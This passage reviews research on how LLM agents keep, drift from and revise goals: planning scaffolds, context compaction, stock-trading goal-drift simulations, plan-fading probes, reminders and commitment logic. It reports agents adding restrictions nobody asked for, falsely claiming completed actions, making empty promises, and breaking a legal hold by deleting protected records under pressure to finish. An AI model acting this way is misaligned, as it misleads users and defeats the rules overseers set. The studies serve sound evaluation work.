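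Kim, Rhee and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison in *ReflAct*, using stronger and weaker models. One agent planned before its first action and then acted without further reasoning. With GPT-4o, it completed 85.8% of ALFWorld's household tasks, almost the same as ReAct's 85.1%. With the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, it completed only 14.7% of ScienceWorld's simulated school science experiments, compared with ReAct's 27.5%. Kim and colleagues suggest that weaker models have trouble remembering and following an early plan. But the planning agent also couldn't reason about what it found along the way, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of planning ahead.

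ReAcTree's results depend on its memory and on how it combines subgoals. Choi and colleagues tested it without either of its memory systems, giving every agent one fixed example instead. With Qwen 2.5 72B, ReAcTree still completed 31% of tasks, compared with 13% for ReAct. With the 7B version, it completed only 2%, compared with 7% for ReAct. Choi and colleagues think the smaller model couldn't follow the more complicated example that ReAcTree requires.

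They also tested a tree that could put subgoals in sequence but could not specify a fallback. The 72B model's success rate was 46% with this tree and 61% with one that also allowed fallbacks. A large part of the benefit therefore came from planning what to do if a subgoal fails.

### HiAgent on a newer model

In October 2026, Zeng and colleagues compared Hippocam with other designs, including HiAgent. Every agent used DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash for its main work. The table also includes ACE, which has no goal stack but writes lessons from earlier tasks into a "playbook" for later ones. The third test, StreamBench, gives the agent a series of medical diagnosis and tool-selection problems and shows it the correct answer after each one.

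| Test | Plain agent | HiAgent | ACE | Hippocam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (tasks completed) | 78.4% | 85.1% | 97.8% | 97.8% |
| ScienceWorld (average progress) | 66.9% | 56.7% | 91.9% | 81.9% |
| StreamBench (correct answers) | 69.0% | 69.0% | 75.0% | 81.7% |

HiAgent's gain on ALFWorld amounts to nine more successes out of 134 tasks in a single run, so it may be partly luck. On ScienceWorld, it scored about ten points lower than the plain agent. It tied on StreamBench because a small gain on diagnosis was offset by an equally small loss on choosing tools. None of these results is close to the doubling that Hu and colleagues found with GPT-4 Turbo, although they used different tasks.

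But the rerun put HiAgent at a disadvantage. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash can read a million tokens, but Zeng and colleagues limited HiAgent's prompt to 8,192. They also let its session continue from one task to the next, so text from old tasks could take up some of that space. In another of their tests, HiAgent answered 97% of questions about changing facts when the facts came to 6,000 tokens, but none when they came to 32,000, which suggests how much the limit could matter. The loss on ScienceWorld could therefore come from the small context rather than the subgoals. A fairer test would give HiAgent and the plain agent the same context limit and start each task afresh.

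### Why Hippocam's success does not prove that stacks work

Hippocam did much better than the plain agent on all three tests, but it also remembers what it learned on earlier tasks, and the plain agent doesn't. ACE, which has memory but no goal stack, equalled Hippocam on ALFWorld and beat it by ten points on ScienceWorld. A-Mem, another such system, scored 95.5% on ALFWorld and 87.2% on ScienceWorld.

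Zeng and colleagues removed several parts of Hippocam to see what each contributed, but they never removed the stack. In the most relevant experiment, they stopped giving the summarising model the agent's current goals. Janus, the model that maintains the stack, kept running as before. They tested Hippocam on GoodAI LTM, a long conversation containing several tasks. Its score fell from 85.1% to 77.8% when the tasks came one at a time, and from 88.7% to 65.6% when they overlapped.

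Changes in the summaries could explain this. Without the goals, the summaries kept 63% of the irrelevant filler in the conversation, up from 14%. Knowing the goal seems to help a model decide what to remember, but the evidence that it also improves the final score is weaker. A statistical test on the overlapping tasks gave a p-value of 0.11, so a difference this large would not be very surprising if the goals had no effect. Zeng and colleagues also found that some of the lost points came from how the agent phrased its answers or how the test graded them.

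The other ablations concern memory:

- **Older history:** When Zeng and colleagues deleted old text instead of compressing it, accuracy at choosing tools fell from 78.7% to 65.7%. Success on ALFWorld rose slightly, from 97.8% to 100%, but the agent needed 11.7 actions per task instead of 9.6.
- **Recall:** Without the tool for reopening old messages, accuracy on questions about 64,000 tokens of changing facts fell from 41% to 27%.

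Researchers could measure what the goal stack contributes by keeping Hippocam's memory and switching Janus off. Until someone does, the comparison supports the whole system, not the goal stack alone.

### Stating a goal and measuring progress toward it

A goal record might help only because it repeats what the user asked for. Kim and colleagues tested whether repeating the goal is enough. Their design, ReflAct, prompts the model to reflect on its current state in relation to the goal before every action. For example, one agent had to cool a lettuce and put it on the countertop. It tried to use the fridge from across the room, and nothing happened. It then wrote that it was holding the lettuce at the countertop and needed to be at the fridge, so it went there and tried again.

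The table shows how often Llama 3.1 8B completed ALFWorld tasks with different instructions about what to write before acting.

| What the model writes before each action | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 21.6% |
| The goal | 20.9% |
| The current state and the goal | 29.9% |
| A thought about what to do next (ReAct) | 29.1% |
| How the current state relates to the goal (ReflAct) | 60.5% |

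Repeating the goal was no better than writing nothing, presumably because the goal was already in the prompt. Comparing the goal with the situation doubled ReAct's success rate. The instruction to make this comparison may not account for the whole improvement, since Kim and colleagues also rewrote the worked example in the prompt to show this kind of reflection. Even so, the result suggests that a stored goal helps little if the agent only copies it out. For example, an agent looking for a hotel needs to notice that it has found the venue but has not yet checked any prices.

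ReflAct achieved this without a goal stack, using only the model's passing reasoning. Kim and colleagues also gave agents plans that another system had learned from other tasks. These plans helped ReAct substantially. With ReflAct, they helped GPT-4o slightly and made Llama 3.1 8B slightly worse, perhaps because some didn't suit the new tasks. An agent that already checks its progress may have less to gain from a written plan.

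The same study shows why a bad goal or thought can be worse than none. Kim and colleagues measured how strongly a thought narrows the model's choice of action, using entropy:

$$\mathcal{H}_t = -\sum_{a} \pi(a \mid c_t)\log \pi(a \mid c_t)$$

Here $\pi(a \mid c_t)$ is the probability that the model chooses action $a$ given the context $c_t$. Entropy is high when the model spreads its probability over many actions and low when it strongly favours one. Writing a thought first makes the agent much more decisive, whether or not the thought is right. Llama 3.1 8B had an average entropy of 1.23 when it acted without a thought and 0.30 when it wrote one first.

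In one failure, a ReAct agent looking for a bar of soap decided to go back to a cabinet it had already searched and got stuck in a loop. With both GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, an agent with no thoughts completed some tasks that ReAct failed. ReflAct was never the only agent to fail a task.

### When the plan is good and the agent still fails

An agent can have a correct plan for booking a hotel and still fail because it can't find the right button. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (Aghzal, Stein and Yao, 2026) uses 104 tasks on live websites to test separately how well models write plans, carry them out, and revise them after a failure.

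Their most informative experiment gave the agents plans based on the steps that human experts had marked as essential to each task. A model turned these steps into short plans, and the researchers corrected the wording. With these plans, gpt-5-nano completed all the subgoals in 38.5% of cases and succeeded at 36.4% of the tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded at 29.2% and Gemini 2.5 Flash at 17.3%. Better planning could not have fixed most of these failures, since the plans were already good. All three are small, cheap models, and stronger ones may be better at using websites. The success rates also depend on the judgement of gpt-5-nano, which graded all three models, including itself, although the researchers checked a sample by hand.

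The agents struggled with basic actions. gpt-5-nano's actions changed nothing on the page 34.2% of the time, and when it tried to open a link directly, the page didn't exist 32% of the time. When the model had to write out each action in full, 34% of its actions were invalid, compared with 2% when it could choose from a numbered list.

The plans that gpt-5-nano wrote for itself were instead too long, averaging 5.5 subgoals against 3.0 in the human plans. They rarely missed a step in the human plan, but about 29% of their steps matched nothing in it. Plans in PDDL, a formal language that specifies the conditions and effects of each step, were shorter and had about half as many unmatched steps. Agents carried them out almost as well as the human plans.

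Aghzal and colleagues let the agent revise its plan once after it failed. Revision substantially improved its success rate, even though the new plans were less like the human ones. The share of human steps missing from the PDDL plans rose from 2.2% to 14.5%. When the agent revised its plan, it had already seen how the website worked, so it could write a plan that suited the site.

Missing or wrong subgoals also caused few of ReAcTree's failures. Choi and colleagues examined all 39 tasks that it failed with Qwen 2.5 72B, and found that the agent had left out a subgoal or written a wrong one in only four. In 13 it searched badly, for instance by staying in one room, and in 12 it made a mistake while acting, such as confusing two objects. The other ten tasks had vague instructions, such as a request for "2 drinks" that didn't specify which drinks.

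### Do stronger models still benefit?

Whether weaker or stronger models benefit more from explicit goals depends on how complicated the design is. ReflAct, a one-sentence instruction, helped the weakest model most. On ALFWorld, it added 31 points to ReAct's success rate with Llama 3.1 8B, 13 with GPT-4o-mini, 8 with GPT-4o and 2 with Llama 3.1 70B. ReAcTree is more complicated, and without its memory it helped only the larger of the two Qwen models. A weak model may need more help staying on track but may be unable to use an elaborate goal hierarchy.

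GPT-4o completed 93.3% of ALFWorld tasks with ReflAct, so the benchmark is too easy to show whether explicit goals still help the best models. Anthropic leaves Claude Code's task list off by default for newer models, which suggests that they benefit less from it, but this isn't experimental evidence.

The newest model in any of these studies, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, is a low-cost model, and its ALFWorld tasks took at most 30 actions. Today's strongest models often work on software tasks that would take a person a working day or more. Experiments on household tasks and short legal questions can't show whether a goal stack would help with such long tasks.

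### What the goals cost

Writing goals adds text to an agent's context, but the context can still end up shorter if the scaffold uses the goals to decide what to remove. In the tyre experiment, subgoals alone made the context 12.8% longer and the run 5.7% slower than the plain agent's. The full HiAgent made the context 26.4% shorter and the run 22.4% faster, partly because it finished in fewer steps.

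ReAcTree improves results but takes longer. On 19 tasks that ReAcTree and ReAct both completed with Llama 3.1 70B, ReAcTree took an average of 199 seconds and ReAct took 109. Choi and colleagues attribute the difference to extra decisions, but ReAcTree made only 25% more decisions and took 82% longer, so something else must also have slowed it down. Each decision used about the same number of tokens in both designs. ReAcTree's longest prompt was shorter, at about 7,000 tokens compared with 8,300, because each of its agents reads only about its own subgoal.

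The tree could also save money by allowing the use of a smaller model. With Llama 3.1 8B, ReAcTree completed 30% of the household tasks, close to the 33% that ReAct completed with the 70B model. It averaged 70 seconds on the 19 shared tasks, faster than either of the agents using the larger model.

Over 300 tool-selection tasks, Hippocam read an average of 246,000 tokens per task, counting text again each time a model reread it, while HiAgent read 7,700. Most of Hippocam's text was cheap because the provider had already processed and stored it. Zeng and colleagues put the cost per task at 1.25 cents for Hippocam and 0.24 cents for HiAgent. Hippocam was right 78.7% of the time, compared with 61.3% for HiAgent, but each correct answer cost about four times as much. Summarising completed goals made up less than 1% of Hippocam's cost, while compressing the older history made up 34%.

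ReflAct needs no extra model calls, and its reflections are only slightly longer than ReAct's thoughts. They also led to fewer impossible actions. ReflAct is therefore a sensible first thing to try for a designer with a small budget.

### What a success rate hides

A higher success rate shows that a design worked better, but not that the agent used its goals. Suppose the hotel agent has a perfect goal stack and books the right room. It might have followed the stack, or it might have ignored it and worked from the user's request at the top of the prompt, but the booking counts as a success either way. If the hotel's website crashes, the attempt counts as a failure whether or not the agent followed the stack, even though the stack had nothing to do with the crash.

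The success rate can also be wrong. Kim and colleagues found a bug in ScienceWorld and in Jericho, a collection of text adventures, that sometimes marked a task as successful when the agent had made little progress. In Jericho this could happen even if the agent had died. They used their own measure instead, counting a ScienceWorld task as a success if the agent earned at least 70% of the available progress score. Zeng and colleagues report the average progress score on ScienceWorld, so the two papers' percentages for this test can't be compared directly.

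Measures of progress give partial credit. Hu and colleagues divide the number of conditions the agent has met by the number the task requires:

$$\text{progress} = \frac{\text{conditions met}}{\text{conditions required}}$$

A task counts as a success only when its progress equals 1. In the text adventures, HiAgent raised the success rate only from 5% to 10%, but average progress rose from 13.5% to 29.9%, so the success rate alone doesn't show most of the improvement. When Hu and colleagues removed the function for retrieving old details, success on the tyre task fell from 60% to 50%, but progress rose slightly, from 75.8% to 76.9%. The drop in success is therefore weak evidence that the function helps.

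Agents with similar success rates can still differ in how many actions they need. Hippocam completed nearly all its ALFWorld tasks with or without compressed history, but took about two more actions per task without it.

None of these measures shows whether the agent followed its own goals. The task designers set the conditions in Hu and colleagues' formula, and an agent can meet them while its written subgoals describe something else. Aghzal and colleagues count how many of its own subgoals the agent completes, but an agent can raise that figure by setting easier ones, such as "open the hotel's website" instead of "find a room for under 180 euros". Researchers can get closer to an answer by changing only the written goal and seeing whether the agent acts differently.

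## Do agents keep to their goals over long tasks?

During a long task, a goal's text can stay in the agent's context, the goal can keep influencing the model's next step, and the agent's actions can keep serving the goal. These do not always happen together. The hotel agent may ignore a 180-euro limit that is still in its prompt, or stay under it only because every hotel near the venue is cheap. Researchers therefore measure the three separately. They search the context for the goal's text, compare what the model does with and without that text, and score the agent's actions.

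### What context compression removes

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) examines which instructions survive compaction, the compression of a coding agent's context. In one test, the agent has to write its own version of a program that it can run but not read. The prompt sets three rules: don't copy the original, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. When the context fills up, the model writes a summary and continues from that alone. On average, the first summary left out about one of the three rules, and by the tenth about two were missing.

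The agents could still check what they were building by rereading their own files, but the rules existed only in the context. When the researchers forced more frequent compression, task scores barely changed for the two models with the largest contexts, so a benchmark that measures only success would not detect the lost rules. In recorded sessions with real users, summaries dropped instructions on how to work and what to leave alone roughly six times as often as they dropped descriptions of what to build. A summary of the hotel agent's work would probably keep "book a hotel" but might lose "don't email the organisers again".

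Summaries can also change the meaning of what they keep. *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026), a case analysis of a coding agent, points out that a summary is new text, and its wording can change what seems settled and how cautious the agent should be. For example, "The Harbour Hotel looks possible" could become "hotel: Harbour". A scaffold that stores the goal outside the conversation, as Codex does, avoids both problems, but only for information in that record.

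An agent may fail to act on information that is still in its context. *OptionWorld* (2026) tests agents as personal assistants that handle simulated insurance, work and housing matters over many days. Nearly half of the failures came after the agent had obtained the main facts in time. In runs where the researchers had saved the model's inputs, over a third of the failures occurred with those facts still in the context. Agents often failed to connect a fact to unfinished work, didn't follow up, or added restrictions that weren't in the task.

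### Goal drift in a stock-trading simulation

In goal drift, an agent's behaviour gradually departs from its assigned goal. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured it in four models that newer ones have since replaced: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. Each model managed a share portfolio in a simulation where each step was one quarter. The system prompt, the standing instructions at the top of the context, set a goal such as minimising the portfolio companies' carbon emissions. Some available stocks suited that goal and the others suited profit, so the agent couldn't pursue both with the same money.

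In one version, emails and news articles pushed the agent toward the other goal for 30 quarters. A pension fund might complain about poor returns, for example, but no message told the agent to change its goal. In another version, the system prompt told the agent to pursue profit temporarily and return to cutting emissions once the fund reached a certain size. The agent had to check the fund's value itself to know when to switch.

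Arike and colleagues scored drift through action and drift through inaction:

$$
GD_{\text{actions}} = \max(0,\ \phi_b - \phi_e) \qquad GD_{\text{inaction}} = \max(0,\ \psi_e - \psi_b)
$$

Here $\phi$ is the share of its available money that the agent invested in stocks suited to its assigned goal, and $\psi$ is the share of its final portfolio in stocks suited to the temporary goal. The subscript $e$ marks the test run, and $b$ marks a baseline run with no pressure and no temporary goal. If an agent invests 80% of its available money in suitable stocks in the baseline and 60% in the test, its score for drift through action is 0.2. The inaction score detects when an agent starts buying the right stocks again but never sells the wrong ones.

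When the system prompt only stated the goal, all four agents drifted under pressure. Scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 when the goal was to cut emissions and from 0.51 to 0.93 when it was to make a profit. The two more capable models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, drifted most from the profit goal. A stronger prompt, which told the agent to ignore the other goal completely, significantly reduced drift in every case.

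The stronger prompt did not fully prevent drift when agents had to switch back from a temporary goal. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters of pursuing profit. Claude 3.5 Haiku mostly bought the right stocks after the switch, but the longer the profit phase had lasted, the more of the old stocks it kept. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never drifted through its purchases in 240 runs. It drifted only slightly through inaction, even after 64 quarters and more than 90,000 tokens.

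Arike and colleagues then tested whether drift came from the growing distance between the system prompt and the current step. They replaced the profit phase with filler of the same length, a single token repeated many times. The agents drifted much less, which suggests that distance alone was not the cause. In another test, they kept the incoming messages but replaced the agent's own replies with random strings, and drift increased with the number of these replies. They therefore suspect that the models were copying the pattern of their earlier behaviour, although most of the correlations behind this idea were not statistically significant. If they are right, each past action that contradicts a goal at the top of the prompt weakens that goal's influence on the agent.

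### Drift inherited from another agent

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, March 2026) repeated the experiment with newer models. Over 30 quarters of pressure, GPT-4o mini drifted again, but GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B showed no drift or almost none.

They then had the newer models take over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted. Each model received the full transcript, with the original profit goal still in the system prompt, and managed the fund for ten more quarters. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further. The versions of Gemini and Claude that reason at length before acting usually identified the right goal but had trouble pursuing it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently.

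In a harder version, each model took over after GPT-4o mini had spent 32 quarters on a temporary goal and then failed to switch back properly. Only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to zero drift within ten quarters. The others mostly invested new money correctly but didn't sell the old stocks, which is the drift through inaction that Arike and colleagues had found in older models. This could matter in ordinary use, because a scaffold that hands routine steps to a cheaper model and then switches back creates much the same situation.

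Some of the apparent drift may have been confusion about the instructions. GPT-5-mini recovered consistently only when the system prompt stated that the whole budget included stocks the fund already held. Menon and colleagues also tested whether models that obey the system prompt over a contradictory user message resist drift better. Qwen3-235B usually obeyed the system prompt but still readily inherited drift.

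The effect also depends on the task. In a simulated emergency room, where agents put patients in order, most models recovered fully after taking over from GPT-4o mini. Menon and colleagues think the simpler choices may have helped. The takeover test under pressure used only one GPT-4o mini transcript, and results varied widely between runs. The experiment therefore shows that a model can inherit drift, but it is weak evidence of how often this happens in practice.

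### Long software projects

Stronger models have since kept to their goals through much longer tasks. In *3D GameDev Arena*, Bai, Jian and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to build 3D browser games from written specifications. A typical build took several hours and around a thousand model calls, and the scaffold compressed the context several times. The researchers sampled the agents' operations from every stage of each build, and a language model judged whether each one still served the task. For GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3, between 96% and 100% of operations did. Kimi K3's lowest share was 84.5%, in the first quarter of its largest projects, so it did not lose the goal as the work went on. Most of its lapses were procedural, such as starting to code when told only to plan.

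Bai and colleagues also checked whether the agents followed the plans they made before coding. On large games, the share of GPT-6.1 Sol's operations that followed its plan fell from 100% to 91.4% in the last quarter of the build, but every sampled operation still served the goal. Nearly all the unplanned work was useful, and much of it came from additions approved after the agent wrote its plan. An observer who compared the agent's work only with its first plan would mistake the unplanned work for drift.

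These projects were a fairly easy test of persistence, because nobody was urging the agents to build something else and they could see from the half-finished game in the project folder what they were meant to build. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) tested coding agents under pressure to break a constraint in their system prompt. The agents did drift, and the paper identifies three factors: how well the constraint agreed with the model's values, how much pressure the agent faced, and how much context had accumulated.

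### Does a plan still influence the next step?

An agent can behave consistently with a plan without using it, for example because the latest observation makes the next action obvious. Mehta and Datta (2026), in *Plans Fade Fast*, looked for influence inside the network. They compared hidden states, the lists of numbers that a model computes at each layer, or stage of processing. Their method, replay pairing, has five steps:

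1. An agent starts a household task in ALFWorld. Before its second action, the scaffold asks for a step-by-step plan and the model writes one. This request and its answer, the plan exchange, stay in the context.
2. Before each action, the researchers record the model's hidden states at the end of the prompt.
3. They feed the same run to the model again, with the same observations, thoughts and actions but without the plan exchange.
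4. They record the hidden states at the same points. They discard whatever the model now proposes to do and continue with the original action, so that the two versions never take different paths.
5. They calculate how far apart the two sets of hidden states are.

The measure in the last step is:

$$\text{contrast} = 1 - \cos(\mathbf{h}_A, \mathbf{h}_B)$$

$\mathbf{h}_A$ is a hidden state from the version with the plan exchange, and $\mathbf{h}_B$ is the matching hidden state from the version without it. The contrast is 0 if they point in the same direction and grows as the angle between them increases.

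Mehta and Datta ran Llama-3.1-70B on 80 tasks and averaged the contrast over 15 layers. Before the plan, the contrast was practically zero, as expected, since the two histories are identical up to that point. It was 0.453 at the first action after the plan and fell to 0.110 at the second. In the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, it fell from 0.382 to 0.068.

In Qwen3-32B, which reasons before it acts, the contrast grew to about 0.13 over the run, so rapid fading is not a general property of language models. This result comes from only 15 tasks with longer runs, so it doesn't show that reasoning caused the difference.

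The falling contrast does not prove that Llama forgot its plan. Mehta and Datta describe several confounds:

- **Length and structure:** Removing the exchange shortens the history, shifts the position of everything after it and changes the shape of the conversation. Part of the contrast could come from these changes. To find out, researchers would have to replace the plan with unrelated text of the same length, or with a shuffled plan.
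- **Repeated plan text:** The agent's later thoughts may mention the plan. If the agent writes "next I need to heat the potato, as planned", the replay puts that part of the plan back into the version that is supposed to lack it.
- **Uneven editing:** Deleting the model's reasoning from only one version creates a difference of its own. In one reasoning model, this produced a contrast of about 0.02 before the plan had even appeared.

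The drop could also have an innocent explanation. If the plan sends the agent to the fridge and it goes there, both versions of the history now show the agent at the fridge. The plan has affected the run, but the model no longer needs to read the plan to determine the agent's location.

*Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) tests whether shortening an agent's history changes what it does next. It stops a run at a decision and samples 24 possible next actions from the full history, then does the same with a summary and with other shortened versions. Comparing these actions shows whether the missing text would change the agent's behaviour, which a difference in hidden states can't establish. Revised goals and failed tool calls matter most here because they should change what the agent does next. The paper finds that a summary can distort their effect, but its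 experiments do not fully distinguish between information the summary left out and information it kept but the agent failed to use.

### Does protecting the plan help?

Mehta and Datta also let agents act with shortened histories. They ran Llama-3.1-70B five times on each of 30 ALFWorld tasks under four policies. Every shortened history kept the system prompt and the four latest messages.

| What the agent could read | Successful runs out of 150 | Success rate |
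|---|---|---|
| Full history | 85 | 56.7% |
| Shortened history | 33 | 22.0% |
| Shortened history and the plan exchange | 31 | 20.7% |
| Shortened history, with a plan reminder when a detector judged one necessary | 37 | 24.7% |

Keeping the plan when the history was shortened did not help, so in this experiment the plan was not enough by itself. It may still have been useful, because the agent was still missing nearly all its earlier observations and actions. An agent that no longer knows which cupboards it has searched can fail even with a perfect plan.

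To measure what the plan contributes, researchers would have to delete only the plan exchange from a complete history and let the agent continue. The amount of text also differed between policies, and the researchers kept only the overall totals, so a proper statistical comparison isn't possible. In a separate experiment, they repeatedly reinserted the plan as the agent worked, but agents with and without these reminders solved almost the same number of tasks. This fits Kim and colleagues' finding that merely restating the goal did not help Llama 3.1 8B.

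Mehta and Datta recommend that scaffolds preserve the state of the task, including constraints, recent observations, important results and unresolved subgoals. The hotel agent would then keep the list of hotels it has already rejected as well as its goal of finding a hotel.

### Remembering to act later

An agent can't act on some goals right away. For example, a user might tell the hotel agent to cancel the room if the conference moves online. The agent has nothing to do until that happens, and then it has to remember the instruction without a reminder. Psychologists call this ability prospective memory.

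*TriggerBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models bring up a relevant fact unprompted, separately from whether they can recall it when asked. In one example, a user mentions putting a cello in the boot of a taxi and later says that they have arrived. A good assistant would remind them about the cello. When asked directly about facts like this, leading models answered about 98% of the questions correctly in conversations of up to 100,000 tokens, but their unprompted reminders became less reliable as the conversations grew.

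GPT-5.2, set to reason at length, gave 93% of the needed reminders in conversations of 40,000 tokens, but 78% if the user made another request at the same moment. When the user had already dealt with the problem, it correctly stayed silent only 44% of the time, even in short conversations.

*PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026) tests whether a written record of pending tasks helps agents carry them out. The agents go through a simulated week of 80 steps, with 81 tasks to carry out at the right time or after the right event. Some cues appear only if the agent checks a clock, an inbox or another source. The F1 score penalises both missed tasks and actions at the wrong time. The table gives results for eight models. The counts of wrong actions are totals across all eight, and the last two columns show how many tasks the agents carried out on time.

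| Set-up | Average score | Wrong actions | Tasks from an earlier day | Tasks the user changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agent | 60.0% | 199 | 44.6% | 37.5% |
| To-do list | 62.8% | 134 | 37.5% | 41.7% |
| Reminders to check for cues, if the agent wants them | 65.1% | 178 | 50.0% | 44.4% |
| Automatic reminders every 30 minutes | 57.8% | 489 | 35.7% | 47.2% |

The to-do list made agents more careful, but it didn't help them carry tasks over from one day to the next. The lower carry-over figure is only weak evidence of harm, since the week contains just seven such tasks and the gap is four misses across all eight models. The list raised Llama 3.3 70B's score by eight points but lowered Mistral Large's by nearly nine. The best single result was 79.1%, from GPT-5.4 with optional reminders.

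Even with a perfect list of goals, an agent has to decide when each one is due. *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* makes this decision a separate step. Suppose a user wants the agent to share some slides once a manager approves them. A message about revisions relates to the slides but isn't a reason to send them. The model compares the stored goal with the new message and chooses to act, look for a missing fact or wait. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, this design raised the PM-Bench score from 52% without memory to 76% and cut the false-alarm rate from 22.5% to 10%. The best other memory system scored 73%, so most of the improvement did not require this design. The scaffold also removes a one-off goal as soon as it issues the action, without checking that the action worked. If the email with the slides bounces, the agent no longer has a stored goal to send them.

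### Promises without the means to keep them

A chatbot may promise to remind a user tomorrow even though it won't run again until the user writes. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) calls a promise empty if the agent's tools and scaffold give it no way to carry out the promised action, so the promise remains only as text in the conversation. The agent may lack the right tool, not be running at the right time, or be promising something on behalf of a person it cannot contact.

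Researchers gave agents 293 requests, such as a reminder to pay the rent, and varied which tools the agents had. Four small open models, with 8 to 14 billion parameters, failed in 45.9% of their replies when they had no tools and no description of their limits. They made an empty promise in 37.2% of replies and falsely claimed to have done something in 8.7%. The automatic checker was too strict with some replies, but the corrected failure rate was still at least 31.5%. GPT-6.1 Sol's failure rate was only 4.4%, mostly because it explained what it couldn't do. That comparison is less certain because GPT-6.1 Sol also judged the replies, including its own.

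Giving the small models a scheduler reduced failures to 14.8%, but in 7.6% of the promises that needed a scheduler call, the agent never set the reminder it had promised. Under Bratman's norm of means-end coherence, an agent that stops running after its reply has to set the reminder before the reply ends.

Tang and colleagues tried three remedies. A short description of the agent's limits cut failures among agents without tools to 25%, but made no difference to agents with a scheduler. Direct instructions to use the right tool or decline worked better, but the agents then refused more requests they could have met. A checker that had the model rewrite faulty replies removed slightly more failures than the instructions did, with fewer needless refusals. But the checker only made the replies honest, and none of the remedies reliably got the models to set the reminder.

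### Scheduling a message without fixing it

A scheduler can also carry out a plan that no longer makes sense. Suppose a user mentions an interview tomorrow and the agent schedules a good-luck message for the morning. If the interview is cancelled that evening, an ordinary timer will send the message anyway. *Proactive AI* (Yang, 2026) proposes a queue of future actions that the agent can change one by one. A "Send" action contains a prepared message. A "Reconsider" action, which suits plans that might go out of date, reserves a time for the agent to decide whether to write and what to write.

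Before the scaffold carries out either kind of action, the agent checks it against the latest conversation and confirms, changes or cancels it. Yang cites both Bratman and the work of Cohen and Levesque for the idea that plans should last but remain open to revision. Unlike Rosie, the repair robot that normally sticks to its plan, Yang's agent reconsiders every message when it falls due. This requires at least one extra decision per message, which is worthwhile if it stops the agent from congratulating someone on an interview they have lost.

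The design also includes a regular wake-up, so the agent can start a conversation without waiting for the user. An operator can set a maximum period of silence, after which the agent must contact the user if the user's permissions and quiet hours allow it, though the agent can choose its words.

### When persistence is unwelcome

An agent may be unable to reach its goal without breaking a rule. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished*, built three such tasks. In one, the agent has to shrink a store of records below a size limit. Deleting all the records it is allowed to isn't enough, and the rest are under a legal hold. The right response is to stop and report the problem.

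The researchers ran four models in Hermes, the agent from Nous Research, with and without an instruction to see the task through and up to six reminders when the agent tried to stop early. This added pressure raised the rate of rule violations from 29.2% to 58.3%. The one commercial model went from no violations to 27.1%. Goal commands in coding agents also restart the model when it stops, so their users have reason to include the rules in the exit condition. Cohen and Levesque's agent drops a goal that it believes is impossible, but a goal of just "get below the size limit" remains possible if the agent can delete protected records.

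The violation rate varied with what the user wrote during the task. Among the three open models, it was 65.3% when the user expressed trust and told the agent to carry on. When the user asked the agent to justify its last action before continuing, it was 41.7%, close to the 38.9% without the added pressure. The users were scripted and there were only three tasks, so the exact rates may not apply to other work.

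Telling agents to keep written notes had mixed results. In a test with three models and no user, Lee and colleagues told the agent to record what it was doing and why. Violations fell from 51.4% to 35.4% overall, but one model, gpt-oss-20b, broke the rules just as often as before, even though it wrote notes in all 48 runs.

An agent can also keep to a goal that is out of date. Menon and colleagues had agents pursue profit for 15 quarters, then changed the goal in the system prompt to cutting emissions without announcing the change. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. This behaviour would have counted as resistance to drift if the old goal had still applied.

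Finally, the assigned goal may be a bad one. In the emergency room task from Menon and colleagues, the agent's goal is to see insured patients before uninsured ones. Reports of patients dying, among other pressures, push it to drift from that goal, and its drift score rises if it moves a critically ill uninsured patient to the front of the queue. The researchers warn that agents that resist drift may also lack corrigibility, the willingness to let people correct them. They add that inconsistency over long tasks currently limits how far a deceptive agent could pursue a harmful goal.

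## When should an agent revise or drop a goal?

An agent needs to reconsider its decisions sometimes, or it may keep trying to book a room for a conference that has moved online, but it will get little done if it reconsiders every decision after every step. Bratman argues that agents should keep their intentions by default, but designers still have to choose which conditions should make an agent drop a goal and how often it should check for them.

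### Blind, single-minded and open-minded commitment

In *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (1991), Rao and Georgeff define three strategies for keeping an intention:

- **Blind commitment:** The agent keeps the intention until it believes it has succeeded.
- **Single-minded commitment:** The agent also drops the intention if it no longer believes that success is possible.
- **Open-minded commitment:** The agent keeps the intention only while the result is still one of its goals.

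If every hotel near the venue fills up, a blindly committed agent keeps looking for a room and a single-minded one stops. If the conference moves online while rooms are still available, both keep looking. An open-minded agent can stop because it no longer has the goal of getting a room.

Let $I$ mean that the agent intends $\varphi$ to come true eventually, whatever else happens. The three strategies are then:

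$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{Blind:}\quad & I \supset \text{inevitable}\big(I \;\mathsf{U}\; \text{BEL}(\varphi)\big)\\
\text{Single-minded:}\quad & I \supset \text{inevitable}\big(I \;\mathsf{U}\; (\text{BEL}(\varphi)\vee\neg\text{BEL}(\text{optional}\,\Diamond\varphi))\big)\\
\text{Open-minded:}\quad & I \supset \text{inevitable}\big(I \;\mathsf{U}\; (\text{BEL}(\varphi)\vee\neg\text{GOAL}(\text{optional}\,\Diamond\varphi))\big)
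\end{aligned}
$$

The symbol $\supset$ means "implies", $\mathsf{U}$ means "until" and $\Diamond$ means "eventually". "Inevitable" means in every possible future, and "optional" means in at least one.

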